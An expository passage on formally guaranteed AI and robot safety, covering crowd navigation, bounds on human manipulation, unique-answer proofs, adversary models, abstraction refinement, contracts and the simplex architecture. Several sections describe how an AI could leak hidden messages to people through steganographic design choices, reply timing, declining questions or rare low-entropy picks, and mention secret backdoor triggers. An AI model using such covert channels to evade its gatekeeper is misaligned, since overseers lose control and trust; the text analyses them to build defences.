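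Wide prediction sets are one cause of robots freezing in crowds. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that overly conservative predictions about nearby people can together block every path. Trautman and Krause, however, argued that the problem has little to do with the quality or uncertainty of the individual predictions, which implies that better predictions would do little to solve it.

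In an evenly spaced crowd with one person per square metre, each half a metre wide, the gaps between neighbours are half a metre, so a robot 60 centimetres wide can't fit through any of them. A planner that knew everyone's path exactly would still find no way through. People cross such crowds because others shift slightly to let them pass, and a planner that predicts people's paths without accounting for how they would react to the robot never finds those openings.

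Trautman and Krause therefore predicted all the paths jointly. Let r be the robot's path and f₁, …, fₙ the paths of the n people. Their model has the form

p(r, f₁, …, fₙ) ∝ ψ(r, f₁, …, fₙ) · p(r) · p(f₁) · … · p(fₙ)

where each p on the right is a separate prediction for one path. The factor ψ is close to 0 if any two paths come too near each other at the same moment, and close to 1 otherwise. Joint paths that lead to collisions therefore become unlikely.

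For example, suppose a robot and a person approach each other in a corridor with room for two to pass, and the robot keeps left. A person who ignored the robot would walk on its side with probability 0.6 and on the other side with probability 0.4. Let ψ be 0.1 if both are on the same side and 1 otherwise. Multiplying by ψ gives weights of 0.06 for a collision and 0.4 for a safe pass, so the predicted probability of a collision is 0.06/0.46, or 13%, instead of 60%. This reduction comes entirely from ψ, which assumes that the person is likely to make room. If the person is looking at a phone and doesn't, the probability of a collision is still 60%.

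In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea with a real robot in a university cafeteria. They extended the model to allow for people with several possible destinations and completed 488 runs. At densities near one person per square metre, the robot did about as well as one steered by a person using remote control. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A third planner, which only reacted to whatever was nearby, failed above about 0.55 people per square metre. In his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman argues that these last two planners capture the main features of nearly any existing navigation method, and concludes that a model of cooperation is critical in dense crowds.

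The runs are good evidence that most people make room for a slow robot in a cafeteria, but a worst-case proof would need everyone to make room. No one has found a way to do without cooperation entirely. *Frozone* (2020) describes a planner that computes where the robot might get stuck or get in people's way, and steers around that zone. It froze less often than the methods it was compared with, but it can't always avoid freezing "without human cooperation".

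A designer can limit the damage by relying on people's cooperation only for progress and not for safety. A cafeteria robot, for example, edges forward slowly enough that it can always stop in time, and waits if nobody moves. The safety proof still holds if people refuse to make room, but the robot arrives late. This works because the robot is safe standing still, so it wouldn't work for an aircraft, or for an ambulance whose patient needs to reach hospital.

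### Overapproximating human psychology

A circle on the road bounds where a person can go, but if an AI talks to people, the model also has to bound what the AI's words can make them do. Ammann's January 2025 post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, led to a dispute about whether this is possible. She had written that guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems so capable that direct contact with them may be unsafe, partly because they might model and exploit human psychology.

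One commenter, who had done part of a PhD on programs that write programs, expected the approach to fail at modelling people. The commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or write a specification that rules out exploiting it. The commenter also asked what fraction of economically valuable work such AIs could do if they were used only for tasks with provably correct and unique answers.

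The second question may be harder than the first. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the university VUB in Brussels, points out that human thinking, unlike software, has no intended function, so it is much less clear where legitimate persuasion ends and exploitation begins. People who have been manipulated are also often the last to notice. Dalrymple and colleagues face the same difficulty with a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The specification could instead forbid advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs.

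In response to the first question, another commenter proposed assuming that people are psychologically safe from any message of fewer than N bits, and limiting how much the AI can communicate. The model would allow only ordinary behaviour from someone who has received fewer than N bits and any behaviour from someone who has received more, which is the right form for an overapproximation. The commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for N, and suggested that it should depend on the period, since 1,000 hostile bits in a minute may do more harm than 1,000 spread over a year. Drugs and other physical influences on the mind would need separate proofs.

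Finding N by experiment looks hopeless except for tiny values. There are about a million 20-bit messages. By the 3/n rule, showing that a single message manipulates fewer than one person in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, so testing them all takes about 3 billion trials. At 100 bits, roughly one sentence of English, there are about 10³⁰ messages. The commenter's idea of using the first few bits to find higher safe values of N would also make people rely on the AI's advice about how much of its advice is safe.

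Another problem with limiting bits is that it restricts only how many messages the AI can choose between, not what they contain. A fire alarm conveys a single bit and can start a stampede. One bit can also select between two 300-page books written to manipulate the reader. A limit on bits is therefore useful only if something other than the AI determines the possible messages.

### Provably unique answers

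Ammann's own proposal does this. She was concerned with *steganography*, which is hiding a message in something that looks innocent. Suppose an AI chooses 200 measurements for a bridge, and each could take any of 16 values without affecting safety. Its choices could then encode 800 bits, enough for 100 characters of hidden text, in a design that meets every requirement.

She suggests that the verifier accept an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit. Even if someone asks for the prime factors of a 600-digit number in increasing order, and the reply runs to 600 digits, arithmetic determines every digit.

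Most engineering problems have many acceptable answers. The person asking can make the answer unique by adding a rule, such as "the cheapest design, and if several are equally cheap, the first in alphabetical order". This can make verification much harder, because the verifier has to rule out every other design to prove that one is the cheapest, but can check that a design is safe by examining it alone. Ammann accepts that uniqueness may sometimes be too strict, and suggests instead limiting the entropy of the AI's choice, which is the average amount of information the choice conveys.

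Entropy is an average, so low entropy doesn't rule out rare attacks. Suppose 1,024 answers are acceptable, and the AI gives the standard one 99% of the time and otherwise picks one of the rest at random. The entropy is only about 0.18 bits, yet about once in every 100 answers the AI can send a message of almost 10 bits. Limiting the number of acceptable answers is safer because it bounds the worst case.

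Even with unique answers, some information can leak:

- A thousand questions give the AI up to a thousand bits, because it can decline some and answer others.
- If the AI can choose which of 1,000 milliseconds to reply in, the timing conveys about 10 more bits. One commenter raised this risk, and the same risk from energy use. Releasing every answer at a fixed time removes the first.
- A mathematical claim is either true or false, but a true one has many proofs. A person who reads the AI's proof is exposed to all the choices in it, so only a program should read it.

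Uniqueness also restricts only the AI. The question "Which of these molecules is the most poisonous?" may have a unique correct answer, but that answer is dangerous no matter who works it out, so the safety specification still has to exclude such questions.

A conversation has no unique correct next sentence, and Ammann concedes that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots. She thinks natural language is so open that formally specifying safety for it "seems intractable". She also considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, unless something like the law of large numbers averages out their differences, as it does for the kettles. So the approach can limit what an AI tells people, but only by giving up most of what people now use language models for. It also doesn't supply the model of human psychology that the critic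 asked for.

### Opponents

Some people will try to make the system fail, and so may other AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests are likely to be inadequate here, because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. In an extreme case, someone could give an AI model a secret trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect without already knowing it.

A worst-case proof treats an opponent as a disturbance, just as it treats bumps in the floor. If the disturbance in the Hamilton–Jacobi formula is a person, the calculation becomes a two-player game. The proof's limit on the damage holds whatever the opponent wants and however clever they are, because it covers every strategy that their available moves allow.

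But the model has to limit the list of moves. Suppose an attacker can set the thermometer reading in the heated tank to any value. They can report 20 °C for as long as they like, so the heater stays on and the water passes 50 °C. No controller that relies on this thermometer can both heat the tank and be proven safe.

If the tank has three thermometers and the attacker can change only one, the controller can use the middle reading. This reading always lies between the two unaltered ones or equals one of them, so it is still wrong by at most 2 degrees. The original proof therefore holds, and the water stays below 48.5 °C. An attacker who can change two thermometers can set the middle reading to anything they like, so the proof depends on the assumption that the attacker can change at most one. No calculation about the tank can establish this assumption. An engineer has to inspect the wiring,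 the locks and the software, and check whether all three thermometers share a password.

The attacker's computing power needs a limit too. In a purely nondeterministic model, an attacker may guess a 128-bit key at the first attempt, so every system that relies on a key counts as unsafe. In reality, trying all 2¹²⁸ keys at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. The usual assumption of perfect encryption rules out such guesses, but it would also have hidden the attacks on WPA2.

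The model must also specify what the opponent can see. The Hamilton–Jacobi formula lets the disturbance respond to the controller's choice. If a guard can watch only one of two doors, a burglar who sees which one always gets in, but fails half the time if the guard chooses by a secret coin toss. A proof that relies on this failure rate holds only if the toss stays secret.

Omohundro made a similar point in the thread under Ammann's post, writing that security needs "a model of the adversary". Proofs about the software are enough if attackers can use only the digital channels the designers provided. If attackers can also reach the machine itself, the proof must model the physical device and cover a wider class of attackers than is common today.

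His own design, in which a gatekeeper lets an AI's output through only with a valid proof of safety, treats the AI itself as a possible opponent. The AI may compute anything, because it can act only by submitting an output and a proof. This assumes that the computers and networks around the AI give it no other way to act, and an assumption of this kind failed in Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

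## Adding detail only where a proof fails

A model of a pedestrian is coarse because nobody has an accurate detailed one. Engineers do have a detailed model of a chip or the storage tank, and they simplify it only because the full version can have too many states to check. So they can start with a very coarse version and put detail back only where the proof fails without it.

In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, showed how to automate this. A *counterexample* is a path through the model that ends in a violation. Their program works in a loop:

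1. Build a coarse model that covers the detailed one, and try to prove it safe. If the proof succeeds, the detailed model is safe too, and the program stops.
2. If the proof fails, take the counterexample that the verifier found.
3. Try to follow the same path in the detailed model. If this works, the violation is real, at least in the detailed model, and the program stops.
4. If it doesn't work, find the group of states where the path breaks off, split that group so that the path disappears, and return to step 1.

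To follow a path, the program starts with the detailed states in the path's first group. At each step it calculates all their possible next states and keeps those in the path's next group. If none are left, the counterexample is a false alarm.

In the three-group model of the storage tank, the counterexample runs from low (levels 0 to 4) to high (5 to 7) to overflow (8). The water can enter the high group from the low group only at level 5 or 6, where the drain opens, so the path stops before overflow.

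The program therefore puts level 7, the only level that leads to an overflow, in its own group. In the new model, the water can move within the low group, between low and {5, 6} in either direction, and from 7 to overflow. No step leads to 7, so the proof succeeds with four abstract states instead of nine detailed ones. If the engineer measured the water in millimetres, the detailed model would have far more states, but four groups could still be enough.

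### Choosing the split

This calculation started from every low level, but Clarke and colleagues' program starts only from levels where the real tank can start, here just level 0. Water at level 0 can't reach the high group in one minute, so the path fails a step earlier and the program splits the low group first. It needs three rounds and ends with six groups: {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7} and {8}. The resulting proof is just as valid but uses a larger model.

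In that first round, the program has to separate level 0, which the path can reach, from levels 3 and 4, which have a step to the high group. Levels 1 and 2 fit neither description, so they could go on either side. Clarke and colleagues proved that when states have many variables, choices like this make it NP-hard to find the split that adds the fewest groups. Their program always puts the undecided states on the side that the path can't reach. This may create more groups than necessary, but it takes only polynomial time.

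Many later tools get the split from a proof that the path is impossible. Rümmer explains the method in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026). The tool cuts the path in two and looks for a *Craig interpolant*, a statement that follows from the first part, contradicts the second, and mentions only quantities that appear in both.

Suppose the cut comes when the water enters the high group. Before the cut, the level was at most 4 and rose by at most 2. After it, the water overflows in the next minute. "The level is at most 6" follows from the first part and contradicts the second, because only level 7 leads to an overflow. The tool adds this statement to the model as a *predicate*, a condition that is true or false in each state. The predicate splits the high group into {5, 6} and {7}. Because the interpolant comes from a proof, it tends to leave out details the proof didn't need.

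A model with k predicates can have up to 2ᵏ abstract states, so 30 predicates allow about a billion. Rümmer describes two ways to limit this growth. One is *lazy abstraction*, in which the tool builds only the parts of the model that its search reaches. The other is to keep a separate list of predicates for each place in a program.

The loop can also work without grouping states. *Explicit-Value Analysis Based on CEGAR and Interpolation* (2012) describes its three parts: a setting for the level of detail, a test of whether a path is feasible, and a procedure that extracts more detail from an infeasible path. For example, a tool that simplifies a program by tracking only some of its variables can refine the model by tracking another one.

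### Whether the loop ends

Every round splits at least one group, and a group with one state can't be split further, so the loop always ends if the detailed model is finite. The tank's three groups allow at most six splits. In the worst case, the program does all the work of the earlier rounds and still ends up with the detailed model.

Some counterexamples go on forever. Suppose a traffic light must always return to red, and the coarse model merges green and yellow into "go". In this model the light can stay on "go" forever. To test such a path, the program doesn't have to follow it forever. "Go" stands for two detailed states, so a light that showed "go" three times in a row would have to repeat one of them, and could then repeat the cycle endlessly. The real light turns red after green and yellow, so three steps are enough to expose the false alarm. (The bound in the 2000 paper gives two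 steps, which is one too few for this example.)

For infinite systems, the loop may never end. Suppose a machine loads any number of crates onto a lorry, adding 1 to two counters, a and b, for each crate. It then unloads them, subtracting 1 from both counters each time, until a is 0. The specification is that b is then also 0. The first false alarm involves one crate, and the tool may remove it by adding the predicates "a = 1" and "b = 1". The next involves two crates, so the tool adds "a = 2" and "b = 2", and so on. The single predicate "a = b" would complete the proof, but the tool is not guaranteed to find it.

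The loop is more likely to succeed if the system really is unsafe. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) proves that the loop eventually finds a real violation in an unsafe system whose states are graphs, if it always handles the shortest counterexample first.

### Continuous and probabilistic models

If the system has continuous variables, checking whether it can follow a path requires reachability analysis. *Abstraction and counterexample-guided refinement in model checking of hybrid systems* (2003) uses reachability calculations of varying complexity. A quick calculation with loose shapes is enough to rule out the path if even the loose set doesn't reach the violation. If it does, the violation may be real or the shapes may be too loose, so the tool needs a more precise calculation. Overapproximated sets can't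 confirm that a violation is real, so to confirm one, the tool has to find an actual history that ends in it, for example by simulation.

In a probabilistic model, a single path may not be enough to violate the specification. If the specification tolerates a 5% chance of harm and each path to harm has a probability of 2%, it takes three paths to violate it. The tool must then test a set of paths. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) extends the loop to such models and shows that finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete.

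A probabilistic false alarm can occur even if every path in it is possible, because the model may assign them too high a probability. In the tank example, separating levels 3 and 4 replaces the range of probabilities for leaving their group with an exact probability for each level. This may bring the paths' total probability below the tolerance without removing any of them.

### Measured savings

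Clarke and colleagues compared their program with a standard model checker on five hardware designs. The standard tool had already dropped every variable outside the cone of influence, so the comparison shows what refinement adds to that. Memory is the number of extra nodes needed during checking in the diagrams that store sets of states:

| Design | Seconds, standard | Seconds, refinement | Memory, standard | Memory, refinement |
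|---|---|---|---|---|
| gigamax | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1,822 | 816 |
| guidance | 35 | 30 | 30,467 | 10,670 |
| p-queue | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1,155 | 1,114 |
| waterpress | 273 | 170 | 129,595 | 3,335 |
| PCI bus | 2,343 | 546 | 926,443 | 350,226 |

The paper claims that refinement reduces memory use during checking by an order of magnitude, but only waterpress shows a reduction that large, with a factor of 39. For the others, the factor is between 1 and 3. Building the model took somewhat more memory with refinement in all five cases.

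A more impressive result came from a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers. Two standard model checkers failed on it. The refinement program simplified 144 variables, needed three rounds, and found a bug that nobody had noticed. But Fujitsu's engineers had already done much of the simplification by hand, cutting the design from 61,500 lines of code to about 10,600.

### False only in the detailed model

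A false alarm is a path that the *detailed model* rules out, but the real system may still be able to take it. If rain can raise the water in the storage tank by one extra level a minute and the detailed model leaves this out, the water in the real tank can rise from 4 to 7 and overflow a minute later.

The coarse model happened to cover this history, because it allowed the path from low through high to overflow. The refinement program tested that path against rules that left out rain, classified it as a false alarm and removed it. The final model is more precise, but it no longer covers a real danger. Further refinement can't restore the path, because refinement only removes behaviour.

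An engineer can reduce this risk by reviewing the paths that the program discards. Each path describes a specific way to reach harm, and the proof that it is impossible shows which assumptions rule it out. In this example, one assumption is that the level rises by at most 2 a minute. Someone who knows that the tank has no lid might question that assumption.

Refinement also needs a detailed model to test against, and there may be no such model of pedestrians or human biology. Trials are a poor substitute, because failing to reproduce a violation only puts an upper bound on its probability and doesn't justify deleting it from the model.

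### Invariants proposed by language models

The specification "the level is below 8" is true of every level the tank can reach, but checking it step by step fails because level 7 satisfies it and the next level, 8, does not. The stronger statement "the level is at most 6" completes the proof, because it holds at the start and every step from a level of at most 6 leads to another. Such a statement is called an *inductive invariant*. Inductive invariants can be very hard to find, but a program can often check one quickly. Researchers now use language models to suggest them. A wrong suggestion wastes time, but it can't lead to a false proof if the checker is sound.

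*CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the invariant needed for a proof is short but hard for a conventional tool to find. A circuit adds the same three numbers in two orders, and the specification requires the results to agree. The proof needs only the invariant r₁ + r₂ = r₃ + r₄, where each r is a register holding an intermediate value. A tool that builds invariants from conditions on single bits needs a number of conditions that grows at least as fast as 2ᵂ for W-bit numbers. A language model that reads the circuit's source code can propose the equation directly.

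Their system gives GPT-5.2 a state like level 7, which satisfies every statement so far but leads to a violation, and asks for a new statement that excludes it. They tested it on three small processors. Conventional tools had settled 146 of 222 checks, with a limit of five hours each. Of the other 76, the system proved all 43 for two of the processors, though one proof finished only after the time limit. It proved none of the 33 for the third processor, which handles numbers one bit at a time, so an error may take almost 100 clock cycles to appear. Some of the 43 proofs also replace multiplication and division with simpler operations, and the system failed on all eight checks that used real multiplication and division. The comparison slightly favours the language model, because the conventional tools worked from a compiled version of the design.

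Suggestions can also slow a tool down, because irrelevant statements make every later calculation slower. In *Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance*, Hu, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o3 for up to five suggestions per problem. Their best setting solved 28 of 33 small arithmetic problems, while two conventional tools solved 13 and 11. On a signal-processing circuit, suggested predicates cut the time from 614 seconds to 3, but suggested complete statements raised it to 3,445. On two other designs, the same engine finished in about 22 minutes without suggestions but ran out of time after an hour with complete statements.

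Results for ordinary software also depend on how hard the programs are. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) reports solving every problem in the Code2Inv benchmark, where an earlier system based on a language model had solved 107 of 133. *ConVer* (2026) has a language model write a contract for each function in a program and refines the contracts when a proof fails. ConVer verified 82% to 96% of 45 C programs, depending on the language model, but only 46% to 62% of a harder set.

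Such percentages don't show how much the language model contributes, because a conventional tool might have solved many of the same problems. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the model's contribution on 866 C programs. For each program, a language model proposes one invariant. The conventional tool UAutomizer then tries to prove the invariant and, in parallel, to prove the specification assuming the invariant holds. If both succeed, the specification holds. In one program, the variable x must never equal 700. The invariant "x is positive" is true but doesn't rule out 700, whereas "x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7" completes the proof, because 700 is a multiple of 7.

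With a limit of 60 seconds, GPT-5.2's suggestions helped UAutomizer settle 21 programs that it couldn't settle alone. With 500 seconds, they helped it settle only one more program than it did alone, so on this benchmark they mostly saved time. They helped more on a separate set of programs that UAutomizer couldn't settle in ten minutes, where they led to 24 solutions.

Most failures were timeouts. Wei and colleagues examined 50 of them and found only 7 incorrect invariants. In 23 cases the language model repeated the specification exactly or almost exactly, and in 9 it proposed something trivial. Five invariants were strong, but the checker still ran out of time. In the remaining 6 cases the specification was false. Newer language models may repeat the specification less often, but better suggestions won't always help when the check is too slow.

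Language models therefore mainly reduce human labour and search. In Ivy, an earlier tool, a person had to look at each problematic state and think of a statement to exclude it. Su and colleagues' system gives this job to a language model. Language models do not change the worst-case complexity. Reachability for general programs is still undecidable, and 32-bit multiplication is still very hard to analyse bit by bit.

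Language models also can't supply missing knowledge of the world in a form the checker can verify. The checker can confirm that "the level is at most 6" follows from the tank's rules, but not that the level of the real tank rises by at most 2 a minute. If a language model could add such assumptions freely, it could complete any proof by assuming that the danger never occurs, for example with "the level is never 7". Su and colleagues forbid their language model to add assumptions or change the design, and count any run in which it does either as a failure.

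## Dividing the system and limiting the time covered

Refinement keeps the model small. Engineers can also make the proof smaller by verifying each component separately, or by covering only a short period and renewing the proof before that period ends.

Examining one component at a time can greatly reduce the number of states a verifier visits. Ten components with 100 states each have up to 10²⁰ joint states but only 1,000 individual states.

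### Assume–guarantee reasoning

A component's safety usually depends on what the other components do, so the verifier can't ignore them. In *assume–guarantee reasoning*, each component has a *contract* that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees about its own behaviour if the assumption holds. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces this approach to Pnueli.

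The proof for the heated tank already had this form. It relied on one guarantee from each component: the thermometer's accuracy, the controller's switching rule and the heater's maximum warming rate. If the controller were a neural network with a billion parameters, the proof about the tank would stay the same, but someone would still have to prove that the network meets its contract.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) states the basic rule for two components, M₁ and M₂. Let P be the safety specification, A the assumption that M₁ makes about M₂, and ‖ the symbol for two components running together. Then

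if M₁ ‖ A satisfies P, and Traces(M₂) ⊆ Traces(A), then M₁ ‖ M₂ satisfies P

The assumption A is therefore a sound overapproximation of M₂, and the rule follows from the inclusion argument. If M₁ and M₂ together could produce a violation, M₂'s part in it would also be a trace of A, so M₁ and A could produce the same violation.

The paper also proves that a suitable A exists whenever the combined system is safe. But the proof uses M₂ itself as A, which saves no work, so the engineer has to find a much simpler A. If each component's assumption needs 5 states of its own, the verifier has to examine up to 500 combinations per component, or 5,000 for all ten. The figure of 1,000 applies to contracts that need no states of their own.

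### Circular guarantees

In the basic rule, M₁ relies on M₂ but not the other way round. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes that it doesn't support circular reasoning. But real components often depend on each other. For example, if the thermometer is accurate only below 60 °C, the controller relies on the water staying below that temperature, and the water stays below it only if the controller works.

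This circular reasoning is harmless because each guarantee relies on an earlier one. The water starts at 40, so the first reading is accurate. The controller therefore acts correctly in the first minute, the water is still below 60 at the next reading, and so on. No component can be the first to break its contract, because all the others have kept theirs up to that moment.

Without a delay, the argument can fail. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) describes two components that feed their outputs to each other, each guaranteeing a positive output if its input is positive. If both instantly copy their input, they meet their contracts, but the number in the loop could be −1 as well as 1. If one component instead outputs its input from the previous step, starting with 1, the number is always 1.

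Their tool, AGREE, avoids invalid circles by putting the components in a fixed order. To prove that a component's assumption holds at step t, it may use:

- the whole system's assumptions up to step t
- every component's guarantees up to step t − 1
- the guarantees up to step t of components that come earlier in the order.

Circular guarantees that something will *eventually* happen are unsafe even with a delay. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow door, and each guarantees that it will eventually go through if the other does. If both wait forever, neither breaks its contract.

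### What contracts leave out

Separate contracts lose the connections between components. Suppose the tank has three heaters on a circuit that can power only one at a time. Each can warm the water by 1.5 degrees a minute, so the water never warms faster than that. But if each heater has its own contract, the verifier has to allow for all three running at once and warming the water by 4.5 degrees a minute. The water can be just below 47 °C when the heat comes on, so the proof's upper bound on the temperature rises from 48.5 to 51.5 °C, and the proof fails. Boxes lose precision in reachability analysis for the same reason.

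The engineer can restore the connection with a joint contract, such as "the heaters together warm the water by at most 1.5 degrees a minute". The verifier then has to analyse the circuit and the three heaters as one component, so dividing the system reduces the work by less.

Contracts that hold only with some probability are easier to combine. If each of ten contracts fails with probability at most 0.001, the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.01, even if the failures are not independent.

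### A flight control system

Backes and his coauthors used contracts to analyse a flight control system that NASA had designed for a simulated aircraft. Four computers each send a signal for every control surface, such as a rudder. Among other properties, they proved that the average of the four signals stays within fixed limits, however many units fail.

Let H be the highest signal a computer sends when all four computers work. A failed computer sends 0, and each of the others multiplies its signal by 4 divided by the number still working. If one fails, the other three send at most 4/3 × H each, so the average of the four signals is at most (0 + 3 × 4/3 × H)/4 = H. If only one still works, it sends at most 4H, and the average is again at most H.

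A careless contract would lose this result. "No computer sends more than 4H" is true, but it allows all four to send 4H at once. The contract that Backes and colleagues wrote limits each computer's signal according to how many of the others are working, so 4H is possible only if the other three have failed. (For two others working, the paper prints the factor as 3/4, apparently a misprint for 4/3.)

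The model had 32 guarantees across five kinds of component. On a laptop, the tool took 7 seconds to derive the whole system's contract from those of the four computers, and 115 seconds to derive a computer's contract from those of its parts. The method is therefore practical for a realistic design, but these figures don't measure how much time the division saved.

The proofs establish that the contracts fit together, but whoever supplies the software still has to show that it meets them. Under the original requirements, the aircraft also had to remain easy enough to fly after a failure, as judged by pilots on a rating scale. That is harder to prove, and the engineers replaced it with two precise properties that are necessary for it but don't guarantee it. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) lists this kind of translation from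 English among the project's main difficulties.

Contracts can also be impossible to meet. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) describes a test of whether any component could satisfy a given contract. In the same flight control system, the test found an error that both the engineers who drafted the requirements and those who formalised them had missed. Such errors are dangerous because anything can be proved from a contradiction. If a contract requires a signal to be 0 and 1 at the same time, a verifier can use it to prove the aircraft safe, even though nobody could build the component.

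Engineers often cannot write a contract for an AI component. For example, nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues point to work by Seshia and coauthors on inferring contracts automatically, so that engineers can specify safety for the whole car rather than for its image recogniser. The same techniques can divide a system by time as well as by component.

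### Short horizons

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited period, so that the proof needed before it starts doesn't have to cover its entire time in operation. If the verifier hasn't approved the next period by the end of the current one, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode.

This helps because reachable sets tend to grow over time, and a new measurement shrinks them. After four seconds, the box for the delivery robot's position was 1.43 metres wide. A sensor accurate to 10 centimetres would cut the width to 0.2 metres. But renewal doesn't reduce the risk from model errors that are equally likely at every step. A hundred proofs of ten steps each give the same (1 − ε)ⁿ bound as one proof of a thousand steps.

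The verifier also has to approve each period of operation before the previous one ends. If it takes a minute to approve ten seconds of operation, the system will spend most of its time in safe mode. Longer periods give the verifier more time, but they are harder to verify.

A proof that a system is safe for the next period should also show that it can be kept safe afterwards. Suppose a car is 70 metres from a wall, driving at 20 metres a second, and needs 40 metres to stop. A verifier that only checks for a crash in the next second approves three seconds of driving, which leave the car 50, 30 and then 10 metres from the wall. It rejects the fourth, but by then the car can't stop in time. If the verifier also checked that the car could still stop at the end of each second, it would approve only the first. The car would then brake from 50 metres away and stop 10 metres from the wall.

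### The simplex architecture

Engineers have used this idea since the 1990s in the *simplex architecture*. It combines an advanced controller, which nobody has verified, with a simpler baseline controller that engineers have proved safe. The system works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. A *decision module* works out where the command could take the system.
3. If the baseline controller could keep the system safe from all of those states, the decision module carries out the command.
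4. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over.

The advanced controller can be an AI too complicated to analyse, because the design switches to the baseline controller before the system reaches a state from which the baseline controller could not recover. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines this design with contracts, and derives each component's switching rule from that component's assumptions about the others.

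Proving the baseline controller safe can be difficult, especially if the system isn't linear. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) removes the need for this proof by checking the baseline controller's plans while the system runs. At every step, the baseline controller takes the advanced controller's command and adds a sequence of further commands meant to bring the system to safety. The decision module checks the whole sequence. If it is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the previously stored sequence.

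A stored sequence has to be *permanently safe*, meaning that the system stays safe while it follows the sequence and then repeats the last command forever, whatever disturbances occur. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system is always safe if it starts with such a sequence and the decision module accepts no others, even if both controllers are wrong.

A decision module that rejects every new proposal also satisfies this theorem, but it makes the advanced controller useless. A second theorem gives conditions under which the advanced controller always stays in control. The advanced controller's commands must never lead to a state without a permanently safe sequence, the baseline controller must find such a sequence whenever one exists, and the decision module must accept that sequence.

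#### Robots and aircraft

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulations. In one, robots start on a circle and cross to the opposite side, and they must stay at least 1.7 units apart. In a run with 12 robots, the decision module rejected ten proposals. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

The other simulation used F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The baseline controller used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system, which the researchers had adapted from two aircraft to many. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet:

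| Aircraft | Closest distance with the networks alone | Closest distance with black-box simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on much larger detours.

The guarantee for the aircraft is weaker than it looks in the table. The decision module checked each plan by simulating it, so the proof covers only aircraft that behave exactly as simulated. With 15 aircraft, a deviation of more than half a foot could have broken the 1,500-foot limit, though only a distance under 500 feet counts as a near collision. A conservative check would have to compute reachable sets for 240 variables, and Mehmood and colleagues doubt that any existing tool could handle that many. For seven robots, whose dynamics are linear, such a check took about 2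 milliseconds.

Speed is another obstacle. The program simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating a minute of flight for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds. The system makes a new decision every 2 seconds. If checks finish late, the aircraft stay safe but keep following old plans.

The decision module's rules also have to be right. For the robots, the module accepts a sequence if it ends with the robots moving in straight lines that never cross. This rule is too weak as the paper states it, because a fast robot could overtake a slow one on a parallel line 1 unit away, closer than 1.7 units. The rule for aircraft is better because it requires the distance between each pair to have been growing for several seconds. Two objects moving apart in straight lines at constant speeds never approach each other again.

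### When there is no way back

Ammann cited black-box simplex as a reason why short proofs can be enough, since the verifier needs to check only the advanced controller's next step or two. But the fallback has to be safe indefinitely, so the design moves the long-term problem to the fallback.

For a car, the fallback can be to pull over and stop. Mehmood and colleagues give their aircraft an initial plan to fly in circles forever. This is permanently safe only because their model doesn't include fuel. Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that circling gives people time to intervene.

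If an AI system publishes a secret or releases a microbe, no later command can undo it. For such actions, the verifier has to prove that the action itself is safe over the whole period in which it could do harm.

Proofs over short horizons can also miss harm that takes time to appear. Suppose a factory puts 1 gram of solvent into the ground every day, and the solvent takes ten years to reach a village well. If the specification is that the well stays clean, every one-day proof succeeds for ten years. By then, more than 3.6 kilograms of solvent are in the ground. The engineer can instead limit the total amount in the ground and carry that total over from each proof to the next. But setting the limit requires a model of the groundwater over at least ten years, which the short horizon was supposed to make unnecessary.

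### Run-time monitoring

All these proofs depend on the model. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, notes that formal methods rely on complete models and fixed assumptions, and recommends complementing them with *run-time verification*, which checks the system while it operates. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and switching to a backup system if they appear.

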